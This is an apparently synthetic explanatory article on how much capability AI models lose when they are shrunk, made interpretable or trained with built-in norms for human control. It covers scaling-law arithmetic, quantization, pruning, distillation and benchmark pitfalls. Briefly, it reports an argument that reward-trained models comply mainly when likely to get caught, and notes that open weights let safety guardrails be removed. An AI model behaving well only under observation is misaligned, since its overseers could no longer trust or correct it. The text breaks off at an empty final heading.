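# The capability cost of making AI models smaller, more interpretable or norm-bound so that people can control them

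## What is being proposed, and how is its cost measured?

Companies have made artificial intelligence (AI) models more capable largely by making them bigger, and nobody, including the engineers who train them, can explain in detail how the largest ones arrive at their outputs. One proposal for keeping such models under human control is to make them smaller, give them an internal structure that people can understand, and set their norms (the rules and values people want a model to follow) through design and training instead of adding restrictions to a finished model. Each of these changes may reduce a model's capability, meaning how well it does its tasks. How much capability is lost and whether people gain more control are separate questions, and experiments can answer much of both.

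### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The function contains numbers called parameters, or weights, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Sizes range from a few billion or fewer in small models to trillions in the largest. The parameters start as random numbers. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

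This shrinking error is called the loss. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Guide Labs, gives the standard definition for models that predict the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all positions in the text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30 nats. Researchers usually measure loss on text held out from training, so that a model can't get a lower loss by memorising the training data.

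Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on a training run. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind a model called Chinchilla, approximates it as six operations per parameter for each training token. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest training runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is more than 800,000 times the compute in the example. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Size and training are no longer the only sources of capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers still train larger models, but they also get significant gains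 by letting a system spend more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers.

Nothing in this procedure makes the parameters meaningful to a human reader. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls language models "grown, not built" and describes researchers' attempts to interpret them. They looked for single neurons that matched single concepts and did not find them. Instead, concepts corresponded to combinations of neurons, and each neuron took part in many combinations, so a network can hold far more concepts than it has neurons. This is called superposition. Researchers learned to map some of these combinations, but by 2024 and 2025 different teams were getting different maps of the same model, and a combination that seemed to represent one concept would also respond to logically unrelated text.

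Two of the leading teams have since changed their plans. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven co-authors, December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability group had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more direct work on safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand fully how its models work. These changes don't prove that ordinary models will stay unreadable, and Lindsey's reasons include an urgent need for interpretability in present-day safety work. But explaining a finished model, which researchers call post-hoc interpretability, has progressed slowly enough that changing the training itself looks worth trying.

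### What counts as control, and what counts as openness

Controllability here means that people can predict, steer, correct and stop a model. Predicting it means telling in advance how it will behave in situations they have not tested. Steering it means pushing its behaviour in a chosen direction while it runs. Correcting it means finding the cause of a bad behaviour and removing it, so that the behaviour does not come back in another form. Stopping it means interrupting it and leaving things in a safe state.

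Official definitions largely overlap. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in a system's functioning. The system must be able to show its state to the controller, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists the human capacities to direct, oversee, intervene in and override a system's actions. The European Union's AI Act legally requires similar capacities for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and halt it with a stop button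 or something similar.

These abilities need different amounts of insight into the machine. A stop button works on a machine that nobody understands. ISO/IEC says controllability can matter most where the underlying technique offers no full explanation, as a partial substitute for one. Prediction and correction seem to need much more knowledge of what goes on inside. So when someone claims that a readable model is easier to control, it helps to know which of the four abilities they mean.

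Openness is how far outsiders can inspect a model's weights, its training data, and the reasons for its outputs. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition covers the weights and the data. It requires an open system to come with its parameters, the complete code used to train and run it, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Anyone may use, study, modify and share the system. A developer could meet all these terms and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Conversely, a company may be able to interpret its own model but not let outsiders inspect it.

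Openness can also work against control. AE Studio (2026), an AI company that does alignment research, points out that once a model's weights are public, anyone can remove its safety guardrails. The developer cannot recall the copies. Anyone who promises both control and openness has to explain who controls the model after its release.

### The argument in four claims

The case for smaller, more readable, norm-bound models rests on four claims:

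1. People control better what they understand.
2. Smaller models, or models built for the purpose, are easier to understand.
3. Norms hold better when developers build them in than when they add them later.
4. The capability lost is small enough to accept.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives a short version of this argument, holding that explainability has to be part of the architecture from the design stage. It advises developers to prefer the more explainable model "when performance requirements are met". The advice is sensible, but it assumes that an explainable model good enough for the job exists.

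All four claims are empirical, although the last one also depends on a judgement about how much loss is acceptable. Any of them can be false while the other three are true.

Understanding a model may not be enough to control it. An engineer might see exactly which concept drove a bad output and still be unable to suppress it without damaging many other behaviours. A smaller model has fewer parts to inspect, but it also has fewer neurons for its concepts and may pack them more tightly. Being smaller is also different from being "built for the purpose", so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

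*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) challenges the claim about norms most directly. It argues that training by reward, the usual way of teaching a model its norms, cannot instil norms at all, because a reward can only make a behaviour more or less worthwhile. A model trained this way learns to weigh the penalty for a violation against the gain, so it complies when compliance is to its advantage and when it is likely to get caught. People enforce some human norms in the same way, through punishment, and where punishment is too weak they remove the option through access controls or by requiring two people to act together. On this argument, a norm that comes from training is no firmer than one added later, since both depend on the penalty. The argument is also meant to cover proposals for training absolute constraints into AI systems.

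This objection does not obviously apply to another sense of "built in". AE Studio describes joint research with Anthropic in which developers train a model so that dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, sits in separate modules, which they can remove before release. The released model then lacks the knowledge, and no calculation of gains and penalties can bring it out. The company reports that this held even when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in. The source is a press release about the company's own work, and it concerns missing knowledge, which is narrower than a norm. Developers cannot remove lying this way, because honest work uses the same abilities. Still, a disposition that training rewards differs from an ability that the model lacks, and the claim about norms may be true of only one of them.

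Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, that models with transparent workings historically faced a severe trade-off between interpretability and capability, because they lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks. They add that recent designs suggest models can have both. Madsen and colleagues report that their own interpretable design has a small capability cost that stays fixed as models scale.

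### Three routes that people often run together

The proposal bundles three changes, and a developer can make any one without the others.

Making a model smaller means giving it fewer parameters from the start or shrinking it after training. This makes it cheaper to run and leaves fewer parts to examine, but doesn't by itself make those parts readable. A small model can also serve as a stand-in for a large one. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that the law should require large AI laboratories to release small "analog" models, scaled-down relatives of their biggest proprietary systems, so that outside researchers can develop safety and interpretability methods on them. The large model would keep all of its capability. Outsiders would inspect only a relative of the system in use, so the plan's value depends on how well findings from the analog carry over to the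 large model. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that they carry over effectively.

Interpretability by design means an architecture or a training method that makes the workings readable from the start. Gao and colleagues offer a useful test for whether a design qualifies: the readable components have to lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A chart that somebody draws afterwards fails this test however helpful it is. Their survey sorts the existing designs into five families, and for nearly every one it names a price:

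- Some models use operations with a clear mathematical meaning, such as a sum of separate curves, one per input. These tend to lose expressive power and to train less efficiently.
- Others tie internal variables to named human concepts, which may limit what the model can represent or require people to supply labels.
- A further group splits the internal representation into independent parts that people can adjust one at a time. The difficulty lies in enforcing the split without heavy supervision or a loss of flexibility.
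- Modular models send each input to a few specialised components, and the routing complicates training.
- Sparse models keep most connections or units inactive, so that small sub-networks form for particular tasks. Strong sparsity can make training harder and may reduce expressive power or robustness.

An interpretable model need not be small. Some of these designs add parameters, and the survey's test sets no upper limit on size.

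The third change is training a model to follow norms, which does not alter its size or interpretability. A developer can train a very large, opaque model to refuse certain requests. The model may then behave well for years without anyone being able to look inside it and confirm why.

Each of the three routes has its own capability loss, and these losses may add up for a developer who takes all three. They may also overlap or offset each other, and results for one route alone cannot show which happens.

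### Measuring the cost

*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) treats interpretability as a constraint on which models a developer may choose. If H is the set of all available models and H_C is the subset that meets the constraint, the lowest loss in H_C can at best equal the lowest loss in H, because every model in H_C is also in H. A constraint therefore never improves the best achievable performance, and may reduce it. But there are usually many models that perform almost equally well, and they can differ a great deal in other respects. If one of them is interpretable, requiring interpretability sacrifices almost no performance. Fazelpour concludes that nobody should assume in advance that a constraint will reduce performance much, or at all. Training seldom finds the best model in either set, so a constrained model can even outperform an unconstrained one in a particular experiment.

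The cost therefore has to be measured. Researchers express it as a difference in loss at equal compute, as a compute multiplier, in benchmark points, or as months of delay. These measures cover capability but not what ISO/IEC calls the cost of control, which is the time, energy and side effects of controlling a running system.

Loss at equal compute is the cleanest of the four measures. It is fairer than comparing models of the same size, which may have seen different amounts of text, or models trained on the same text, which may need different numbers of operations per token. Madsen and colleagues fix a compute budget and train four to six model sizes on it, giving the smaller models more tokens and the larger ones fewer, so that every run lands within 15% of the budget. Plotted against size, the losses form a shallow U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is the best loss achievable with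 that budget. They repeat this at four budgets for both the ordinary and the constrained design, then compare how the best loss changes with compute in each. The compute used by any extra components that make a model readable counts toward its budget.

A difference in loss, such as 0.05 nats, is hard to interpret. The compute multiplier expresses it as how many times more compute the constrained model needs to match the ordinary one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) counts better algorithms as growth in "effective compute", and a capability cost can be counted the same way, as a reduction in effective compute.

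### From loss to compute

The conversion uses a regularity known as a scaling law. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about −0.05. For an ordinary next-token model, Madsen and colleagues measured −0.060, give or take 0.002. In symbols,

L = k × C^(−0.060)

where L is the loss, C the compute and k a constant. Suppose that a constrained model ends up with a loss that is higher by a fraction x at the same compute, and that its loss falls with compute at the same rate. To get back to the ordinary model's loss it needs m times the compute, where

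m = (1 + x)^(1/0.060) ≈ (1 + x)^16.7

Because the exponent is large, small differences greatly increase the compute needed. The table applies the formula to four cases. Its last column converts the multiplier into a delay, assuming, for illustration, that the compute available to a developer doubles every six months.

| Loss above the ordinary model | Compute multiplier | Delay if compute doubles every six months |
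|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1.18 | 1.4 months |
| 2% | about 1.4 | 3 months |
| 5% | about 2.3 | 7 months |
| 10% | about 4.9 | 14 months |

A 10% worse loss means that four fifths of the compute has added nothing to capability. The results are also sensitive to the exponent. With the older paper's value, 0.052 before rounding, the same 10% corresponds to a multiplier of about 6.3. The delay is the least certain of these figures, since it depends on how fast a given developer's compute grows. A university group whose budget stays flat would never catch up by waiting.

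Every study should check the assumption that both models improve at the same rate. If it holds, the multiplier is the same at every scale, so developers can use a measurement on small models to predict the multiplier for large ones. If the constrained model improves more slowly, the multiplier grows with scale. For example, two designs might start with the same loss but have scaling exponents of −0.060 and −0.055. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the second design's loss is about 3.5% higher, and it needs nearly 1.9 times as much compute as the first to reach the same loss.

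A more serious weakness is that a pure power law has the loss falling towards zero, and it cannot do that. Text is partly unpredictable, even to a perfect model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* therefore writes the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their data. The last two terms shrink as models and datasets grow. E does not. It is the irreducible loss, which should correspond to the entropy of natural text, and for Chinchilla it came to 1.69 nats. The part that better training can still remove is the reducible loss, which *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the loss minus the estimated floor.

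The floor changes how an increase in loss converts to compute. Take a floor of 1.69 and suppose, again for illustration, that the reducible part of the loss falls with compute at an exponent of −0.15. For a model with a loss of 2.50, a 5% increase raises the reducible part from 0.81 to about 0.94, and offsetting that takes 2.6 times the compute, close to the 2.3 in the table. For a better model with a loss of 2.00, the same 5% raises the reducible part from 0.31 to 0.41, and offsetting it takes about 6.4 times the compute. The table therefore probably understates the extra compute needed for models already close to the floor.

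Madsen and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by using fits on small interpretable models to predict the loss of one with eight billion parameters. The pure power law missed the real value by 0.47 nats, and the power law with a floor missed it by 0.11. But the floor is hard to estimate precisely. For their ordinary next-token model, they put it at 1.857, with a 90% interval from roughly 1.52 to 1.93. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) recommends using trends in compute to separate the floor from the rest of the loss, because this avoids having to decide when a model has finished training.

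Loss floors also differ between kinds of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) estimates a floor of 2.41 for models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. Part of such a gap can come from how researchers estimate the loss, so a fair test compares a constrained model with an unconstrained one of the same kind, on the same text. If a constraint raises the floor, the constrained model cannot reach some of the losses that the unconstrained model can, even with unlimited compute, and a finite multiplier no longer describes the cost.

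### What a benchmark average can hide

Most users care about how well a model performs tasks, and loss is only a proxy for that. Madsen and colleagues mention earlier work on diffusion models in which ranking by loss did not match ranking by task performance. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure task performance directly, and developers usually report the average over several of them.

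An average can hide a serious loss. Suppose that a constrained model gains two points on each of nine tests and loses 20 on the tenth. Its average falls by only 0.2 points, which looks like noise. But if the tenth test is multi-step mathematics, the model may be useless for a job that the ordinary version does well. The average also doesn't measure abilities that none of the tests cover, and a test that is too easy, or so hard that both models guess, will show no difference regardless of the constraint's effect. Fazelpour similarly points out that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ substantially in other properties that people care about.

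The choice of baseline can also hide a loss of capability. A constrained model may match an older model of the same size only because its better training data makes up for what the constraint took away. Isolating the constraint's effect requires comparing the model with an otherwise identical unconstrained one, trained with the same data and compute, and reporting the results of each test separately.

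## How much capability is lost when a model is made smaller?

A developer can make a small model by training one with few parameters from the start, or by training a large one and then shrinking it. A model trained small mainly lacks factual knowledge, while a large model shrunk after training can keep most of its score on knowledge tests and still fail at long calculations.

### Training a small model from the start

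The scaling formula from the Chinchilla paper shows where size enters. With L∞ for the irreducible loss and P for the number of parameters, it reads

L = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β

The term A/P^α is the loss that comes from having only P parameters, and B/D^β is the loss that comes from training on only D tokens. Cutting P raises A/P^α, and training on more text lowers only B/D^β. A model with P parameters therefore can't reach a loss below L∞ + A/P^α, however long the developer trains it.

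Small models compare better at equal compute, since a model with half the parameters can be trained on twice as many tokens. If α and β are both 0.3, a round number chosen for the arithmetic, the parameter and data terms are equal at the best model size for a given compute budget. Halving the parameters from there raises the parameter term by 23% and lowers the data term by 19%, so the reducible loss rises by only 2%. With about 1.2 times the original compute, the half-sized model matches the original's loss. Shrinking the model to a tenth of its size doubles the parameter term, which is then about as large as the original model's two terms combined, so no realistic amount of training would let the smaller model match the original.

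The formula treats all text alike, though. It gives no hint of which abilities the extra loss comes out of.

### Why facts go first

The year a particular museum opened can't be worked out by reasoning, so a model knows it only if the year is stored in its parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a preprint from the company Pine AI, estimates that storing such a fact takes about 9 bits if the year could be any of about 500. Skills are more compact. For example, one short rule covers every sum of long numbers, so better training can fit that rule into fewer parameters.

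Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store per parameter. They invented biographies for up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a place of work. They trained models of many sizes on this text alone and used each model's accuracy to calculate how many bits it must have stored. Models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. Based on the paper's counts of possible dates, cities and other details, each invented person takes roughly 50 bits, so at the higher rate a model with a billion parameters could store about 40 million such people.

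Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with seven billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain combined. Real models fall short of this because real training text is messier. When they mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one, with 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When they put a special marker in front of the useful text, it fell only by a factor of 2. So small models lack some knowledge because of their training data, and a developer can recover part of it without adding parameters. These experiments used synthetic data, so they don't show how much could be recovered with real text.

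Li tested existing models on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and fitted a line to the scores of 93 models whose sizes are public. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. On that line, a model with 10 billion parameters answers about 40% of the questions and one with a trillion about 72%. A tenfold cut in size lowers scores by about 7 points on the best-known facts and by nearly 30 on moderately obscure ones. The method probably exaggerates the effect of size somewhat, because Li dropped the questions that a smaller reference model had answered correctly and a larger one had not, about 15% of the candidates. Models that refuse to guess also score lower without necessarily knowing less.

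Models lose abilities in the same order when researchers shrink them step by step. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, removed growing shares of the weights from six models and compared separately trained models of different sizes. To separate recalling facts from using information in the prompt, they asked questions with no supporting text, with a passage that held the answer, or with a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training. They also tested whether models could learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt. They could remove 30 to 40% of the weights before accuracy on questions with no supporting text fell by 5% in relative terms. For the same fall, they could remove 50 to 60% when the passage held the answer and 70% when it contradicted the model's training. The models could still learn the classification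 rule with 60% of the weights removed.

These results support the claim that shrinking a model impairs its recall of facts before its ability to use new information. However, the models tested are now old, and finding an answer in a passage is very different from working through a ten-step proof. The results don't show that all reasoning is robust, and the compression results below show that some reasoning degrades easily.

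A small model with a search tool can look up the facts it lacks, and Jin and colleagues recommend supplying documents for this reason. The model then depends on what the search returns, but a person can at least check the documents.

Mixture-of-experts models, a popular design, use only a few of their components for each token, so they need only as much computation as a much smaller model. But their knowledge still depends on their total number of parameters. In Li's data, that total predicted fact recall better than the number used for each token, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 such components lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity while using 8.8% of their parameters at a time. Anyone who wants to inspect such a model must still examine all of its parameters, not just the few used for each token.

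### How fast small models catch up

Small models have improved very quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measure this improvement using "capability density" in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They trained six small reference models and fitted one curve relating size to loss on benchmark answers and another relating that loss to benchmark score. Using these curves, they estimate how many parameters the reference design would need to match a given model's score. The model's density is that number divided by its actual parameter count, so a 7-billion-parameter model that performs like a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

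Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest density (capability per parameter) doubled about every 3.3 months. In one case, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched or beat a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier. The reference models had at most 0.8 billion parameters, so the fitted curves are extrapolated far beyond the data. Xiao and colleagues note that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks.

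The rate at which density doubles depends heavily on the benchmarks used to measure it. The five benchmarks cover general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Li looked for the same trend in fact recall alone, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If density doubled every 3.5 months for facts too, the recall score at a fixed size should have risen by 1.3 points a month. It rose by 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Even at the top of that interval, the size needed for a given level of recall would halve only about every 14 months. Better training has reduced the number of parameters needed for skills, but has done little or nothing to reduce the number needed to recall obscure facts.

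The research organisation Epoch AI measured how long it takes models that fit on a single gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, to match the scores of the world's best models. Using data up to August 2025, it found a lag of 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the same result as a year or less on four measures. On one of them, a set of hard science questions called GPQA Diamond, the 32-billion-parameter model EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% in July 2025. That was almost equal to the 75% of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, but xAI's much larger Grok 4 scored 87% that same July.

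Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months. That estimate also depends on other developers continuing to build large models. Several of the models in Epoch AI's comparison were trained using larger ones, among them small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its large reasoning model R1. If nobody built large models, developers would lose some of the models they use to train small ones, and small models would probably improve more slowly.

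### What longer reasoning can buy back

A small model can make up for some of the capability it loses by writing out more intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI's data allow a rough comparison between two models of about 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek's version of a Qwen model of that size, trained to reason at length, scored 62%. The extra training and the longer answers both contribute to the 15-point gain, but these figures don't show how much each contributes. Longer answers also take more time and computing power, which offsets part of the advantage of using a small model.

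Reasoning improves scores on factual questions only slightly. Li compared 30 models with and without a reasoning mode and found an average improvement of 2.3 points. Scores rose in 18 of the pairs, and changes ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. The benefit was largest for questions of medium difficulty and disappeared for the rarest facts. Li plausibly suggests that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has half stored but cannot supply facts it never stored. Results for OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computing power on each answer, fit this explanation. Three of the four that Li tested scored only about one point above their ordinary versions.

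### Quantization

The remaining methods start from a finished model. Quantization keeps every weight and stores each one with fewer bits. Models commonly use 16 bits per weight, which allows 65,536 different values. Four bits allow 16. A simple 4-bit method goes as follows:

1. Take a group of weights and find the largest, ignoring signs.
2. Divide it by 7 to get the step, so that whole numbers from −7 to 7 cover the entire group.
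3. Divide every weight by the step and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Store the whole numbers, plus one copy of the step.
5. When the model runs, multiply each whole number by the step to get an approximate weight back.

For a group with the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05, the step is 0.9/7, or about 0.129.

| Original weight | Divided by the step | Rounded | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
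| 0.9 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.9 |
| −0.4 | −3.11 | −3 | −0.386 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.129 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |

The weight of 0.05 rounds to zero because the 0.9 in its group makes the step too large. Without the 0.9, the step would be 0.4/7, or 0.057, and the smallest weight would round to 0.057. With 8 bits instead of 4, the step would be 0.9/127, and the smallest weight would round to 0.0496 even with the 0.9 in the group.

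Practical methods limit this damage. They give each small group of weights, often 128, its own rounding step, so that an outlier affects only the weights in its group. GPTQ, a widely used method, also compensates for rounding errors by adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded. AWQ protects the weights that matter most to the model's internal signals. Both usually shrink only the weights, while SmoothQuant stores both the weights and the activations (the signals that pass between layers) in 8 bits.

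Allen-Zhu and Li tested how quantizing models with GPTQ affects the facts they store. Reducing precision from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce capacity, even for models filled to their limit of 2 bits of fact per parameter. Reducing it to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A full model therefore held 2 bits of fact per byte of storage at 8-bit precision, compared with 1 bit at 16-bit and 1.4 bits at 4-bit.

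### Pruning

Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero, and the rule for choosing which ones to remove matters a great deal. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, a newer method, multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of the signal that reaches it, measured on some sample text, and removes the weights with the lowest products. Given a weight of 0.1 on a signal of strength 10 and a weight of 0.4 on a signal of strength 1, magnitude pruning would remove the first, while Wanda would remove the second because its product is 0.4 rather than 1.0. SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights so that each layer's output stays close to what it was.

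Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, removed half the weights of Mistral-7B by several rules and measured perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss. The intact model had a perplexity of 4.37. Wanda raised it to 4.52 and magnitude pruning to 6.29. Removing weights at random raised it to almost 98,000, which means that the model had stopped working. (As the title says, the pruned models also became more biased, even where perplexity barely moved.)

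Setting half of a model's weights to zero does not necessarily shrink its file. Rath and Maliakkal found no saving in storage or running time on an Apple computer, because the machine stored the zeros and multiplied by them like any other number. Developers can make savings by arranging the zeros in a regular pattern. In the 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and some graphics cards can skip them. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or layers, which makes the model smaller but harms it more. Training a model to be sparse from the start, so that people can interpret it, is a separate approach with its own drawbacks.

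### Distillation

In ordinary training, a model learns to predict the one token that came next in the text. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a large model (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token. For example, the text may continue "The nurse picked up the" with "phone", while the teacher gives "phone" 40%, "chart" 30% and "syringe" 10%. The student gets more information per token than the text alone provides, because it learns from a single sentence that all three words are reasonable and roughly how likely each one is.

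Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so developers often shrink a copy of the teacher first, by removing layers or making them narrower, and then train the smaller model with the original as its teacher. This still takes far longer than the other methods. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports that quantizing a model with eight billion parameters took 10 to 17 minutes, while distilling it took an estimated 120 to 140 hours on a large cluster.

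Xiao and colleagues found that the pruned and distilled models they examined usually had a lower density, or capability per parameter, than the original models.

### What compressed models keep

In UniComp, von Rad and colleagues compared quantization, pruning and distillation on the same tests, which covered more than 40 datasets. They applied seven techniques, mainly to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For quantization they used 4-bit weights (AWQ and GPTQ) and 8-bit weights and activations (SmoothQuant). For pruning they set half the weights to zero with Wanda or SparseGPT, either freely or in the 2:4 pattern. For distillation they used existing students with about four billion parameters: two from the Minitron series, which NVIDIA made from Llama, and Low-Rank Clone, made from Qwen. Most scores are percentages of the original model's score, so 100 means no loss. The table gives the results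 for Llama-3.1-8B, with free pruning.

| Method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4 bits | 100 | 87 | 91 | 98 | 68 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 100 | 81 | 93 | 84 | 77 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 97 | 88 | 91 | 102 | 70 |
| Wanda, half the weights | 84 | 40 | 89 | 101 | 85 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights | 86 | 48 | 92 | 101 | 71 |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 95 | 61 | 54 | 84 | 75 |
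| Minitron, fewer layers | 92 | 47 | 71 | 86 | 69 |

Qwen lost less capability than the other model. Its quantized versions kept at least 95% of the original reasoning score and its pruned versions kept 76 to 79%, although the version made with Low-Rank Clone kept only 57%. Pruning and distillation reduced both models' reasoning more than their knowledge.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict what Jin and colleagues found, because the two studies use "knowledge" and "reasoning" differently. UniComp's knowledge tests are multiple-choice, so the model only has to recognise the right answer, while Jin and colleagues made models produce it unaided. UniComp's reasoning tests include GSM8K and MATH-500, which contain mathematics problems with many steps, where an early mistake ruins the answer. Jin and colleagues did not test any problems that long.

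The scoring also makes compressed models look better on knowledge than they are. MMLU, one of the knowledge tests, has four options per question, so blind guessing gets 25%. Llama scored 61.4% before pruning and 40.6% after Wanda removed half its weights. It kept 66% of its raw score, but only 43% of the part above guessing. On GSM8K, where guessing gets nothing, the same model fell from 76.8% to 19.5%, keeping 25% of its score. Correcting for guessing therefore narrows the gap between knowledge and reasoning but doesn't close it. The correction changes little for the Minitron model with fewer layers, which kept practically all of its MMLU score and 39% of its GSM8K score.

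Some of the capability loss from pruning is avoidable. Pruning methods use sample text, usually ordinary web text, to choose which weights to remove. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science problems instead, a pruned Llama's GSM8K score rose from 36.9% to 55%, with no loss on the knowledge tests. Quantized models did not benefit from the change. The researchers suspect that the field has tuned its methods to the knowledge benchmarks commonly used to report results.

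Compression reduces capability most in models that are already small. In a comparison of Qwen-3 reasoning models, pruned versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters kept only 6 to 25% of their GSM8K scores, and even quantization reduced some small models' performance by up to 30%.

For control, the results on reliability matter more than those on capability. Von Rad and colleagues tested six aspects of reliability on 30 datasets to see whether compressed models that kept more of their performance also kept more of their reliability. Across 17 combinations of method and model, truthfulness, robustness and ethics closely tracked retained performance, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. Safety, which covers resistance to harmful requests, showed almost no correlation with it (−0.04). Fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) showed no significant relationship, though 17 cases are too few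 to rule out a moderate one. Llama compressed with GPTQ kept all of its knowledge score but 84% of its safety score, a loss that a developer who checks only capability benchmarks would miss.

### Changed answers behind a steady score

A model's accuracy can stay the same after quantization even when many of its individual answers change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared quantized models with their 16-bit originals question by question and counted flips, answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, but flips often made up 5% or more of all answers and reached 13.6%. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights left the answers nearly unchanged.

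When a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, only one of the three alternatives is right, yet the two kinds of flip cancel out. Dutta and colleagues explain that wrong answers change more often because their probability lead over the second choice is narrower. When Llama-2-70B answered an MMLU question correctly, the probability of its first choice exceeded that of its second by 0.76 on average, compared with 0.43 when it answered wrongly. Rounding the weights shifts all the probabilities slightly, and a small shift is more likely to reverse a narrow lead than a wide one.

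One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of that model's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. On a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions where the original model answers 600 correctly, the quantized model would get 30 of those 600 wrong. About 53 of the 400 wrong answers would also change, and if a third of those became correct, the model would gain 18. Accuracy would drop by 1.2 points, while 48 answers would switch between right and wrong and another 35 would change from one wrong option to another.

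Whether this matters depends on how the model is used. Dutta and colleagues grant that accuracy may be a sufficient measure when the job closely resembles the benchmark. They call flips a warning that behaviour differs, which may or may not lead to visible harm. In longer tasks it often did. On GSM8K, 12 to 30% of answers flipped under one family of compression schemes. When asked what happens to a satellite's orbit if the satellite slows down, the original Llama-2-70B gave the answer the researchers marked as correct. The 8-bit and 4-bit copies each gave a different wrong answer and supported it with invented physics. The researchers picked these examples themselves and judged them by eye, so the examples illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

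Later work has confirmed the general pattern. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds, across nine model families, that the share of changed answers roughly equals the total variation distance between the two models' output probabilities. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a study by Rababah and colleagues that went from 8 bits down to 2 and found that behaviour diverged at moderate settings, where accuracy still looked intact. The paper also examines whether disagreement between two quantized copies of a model can warn a user that an answer is wrong.

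Safety test results for the full model don't carry over to the compressed copy that people will run, so anyone who wants to predict the copy's behaviour has to test it separately.

### The methods compared

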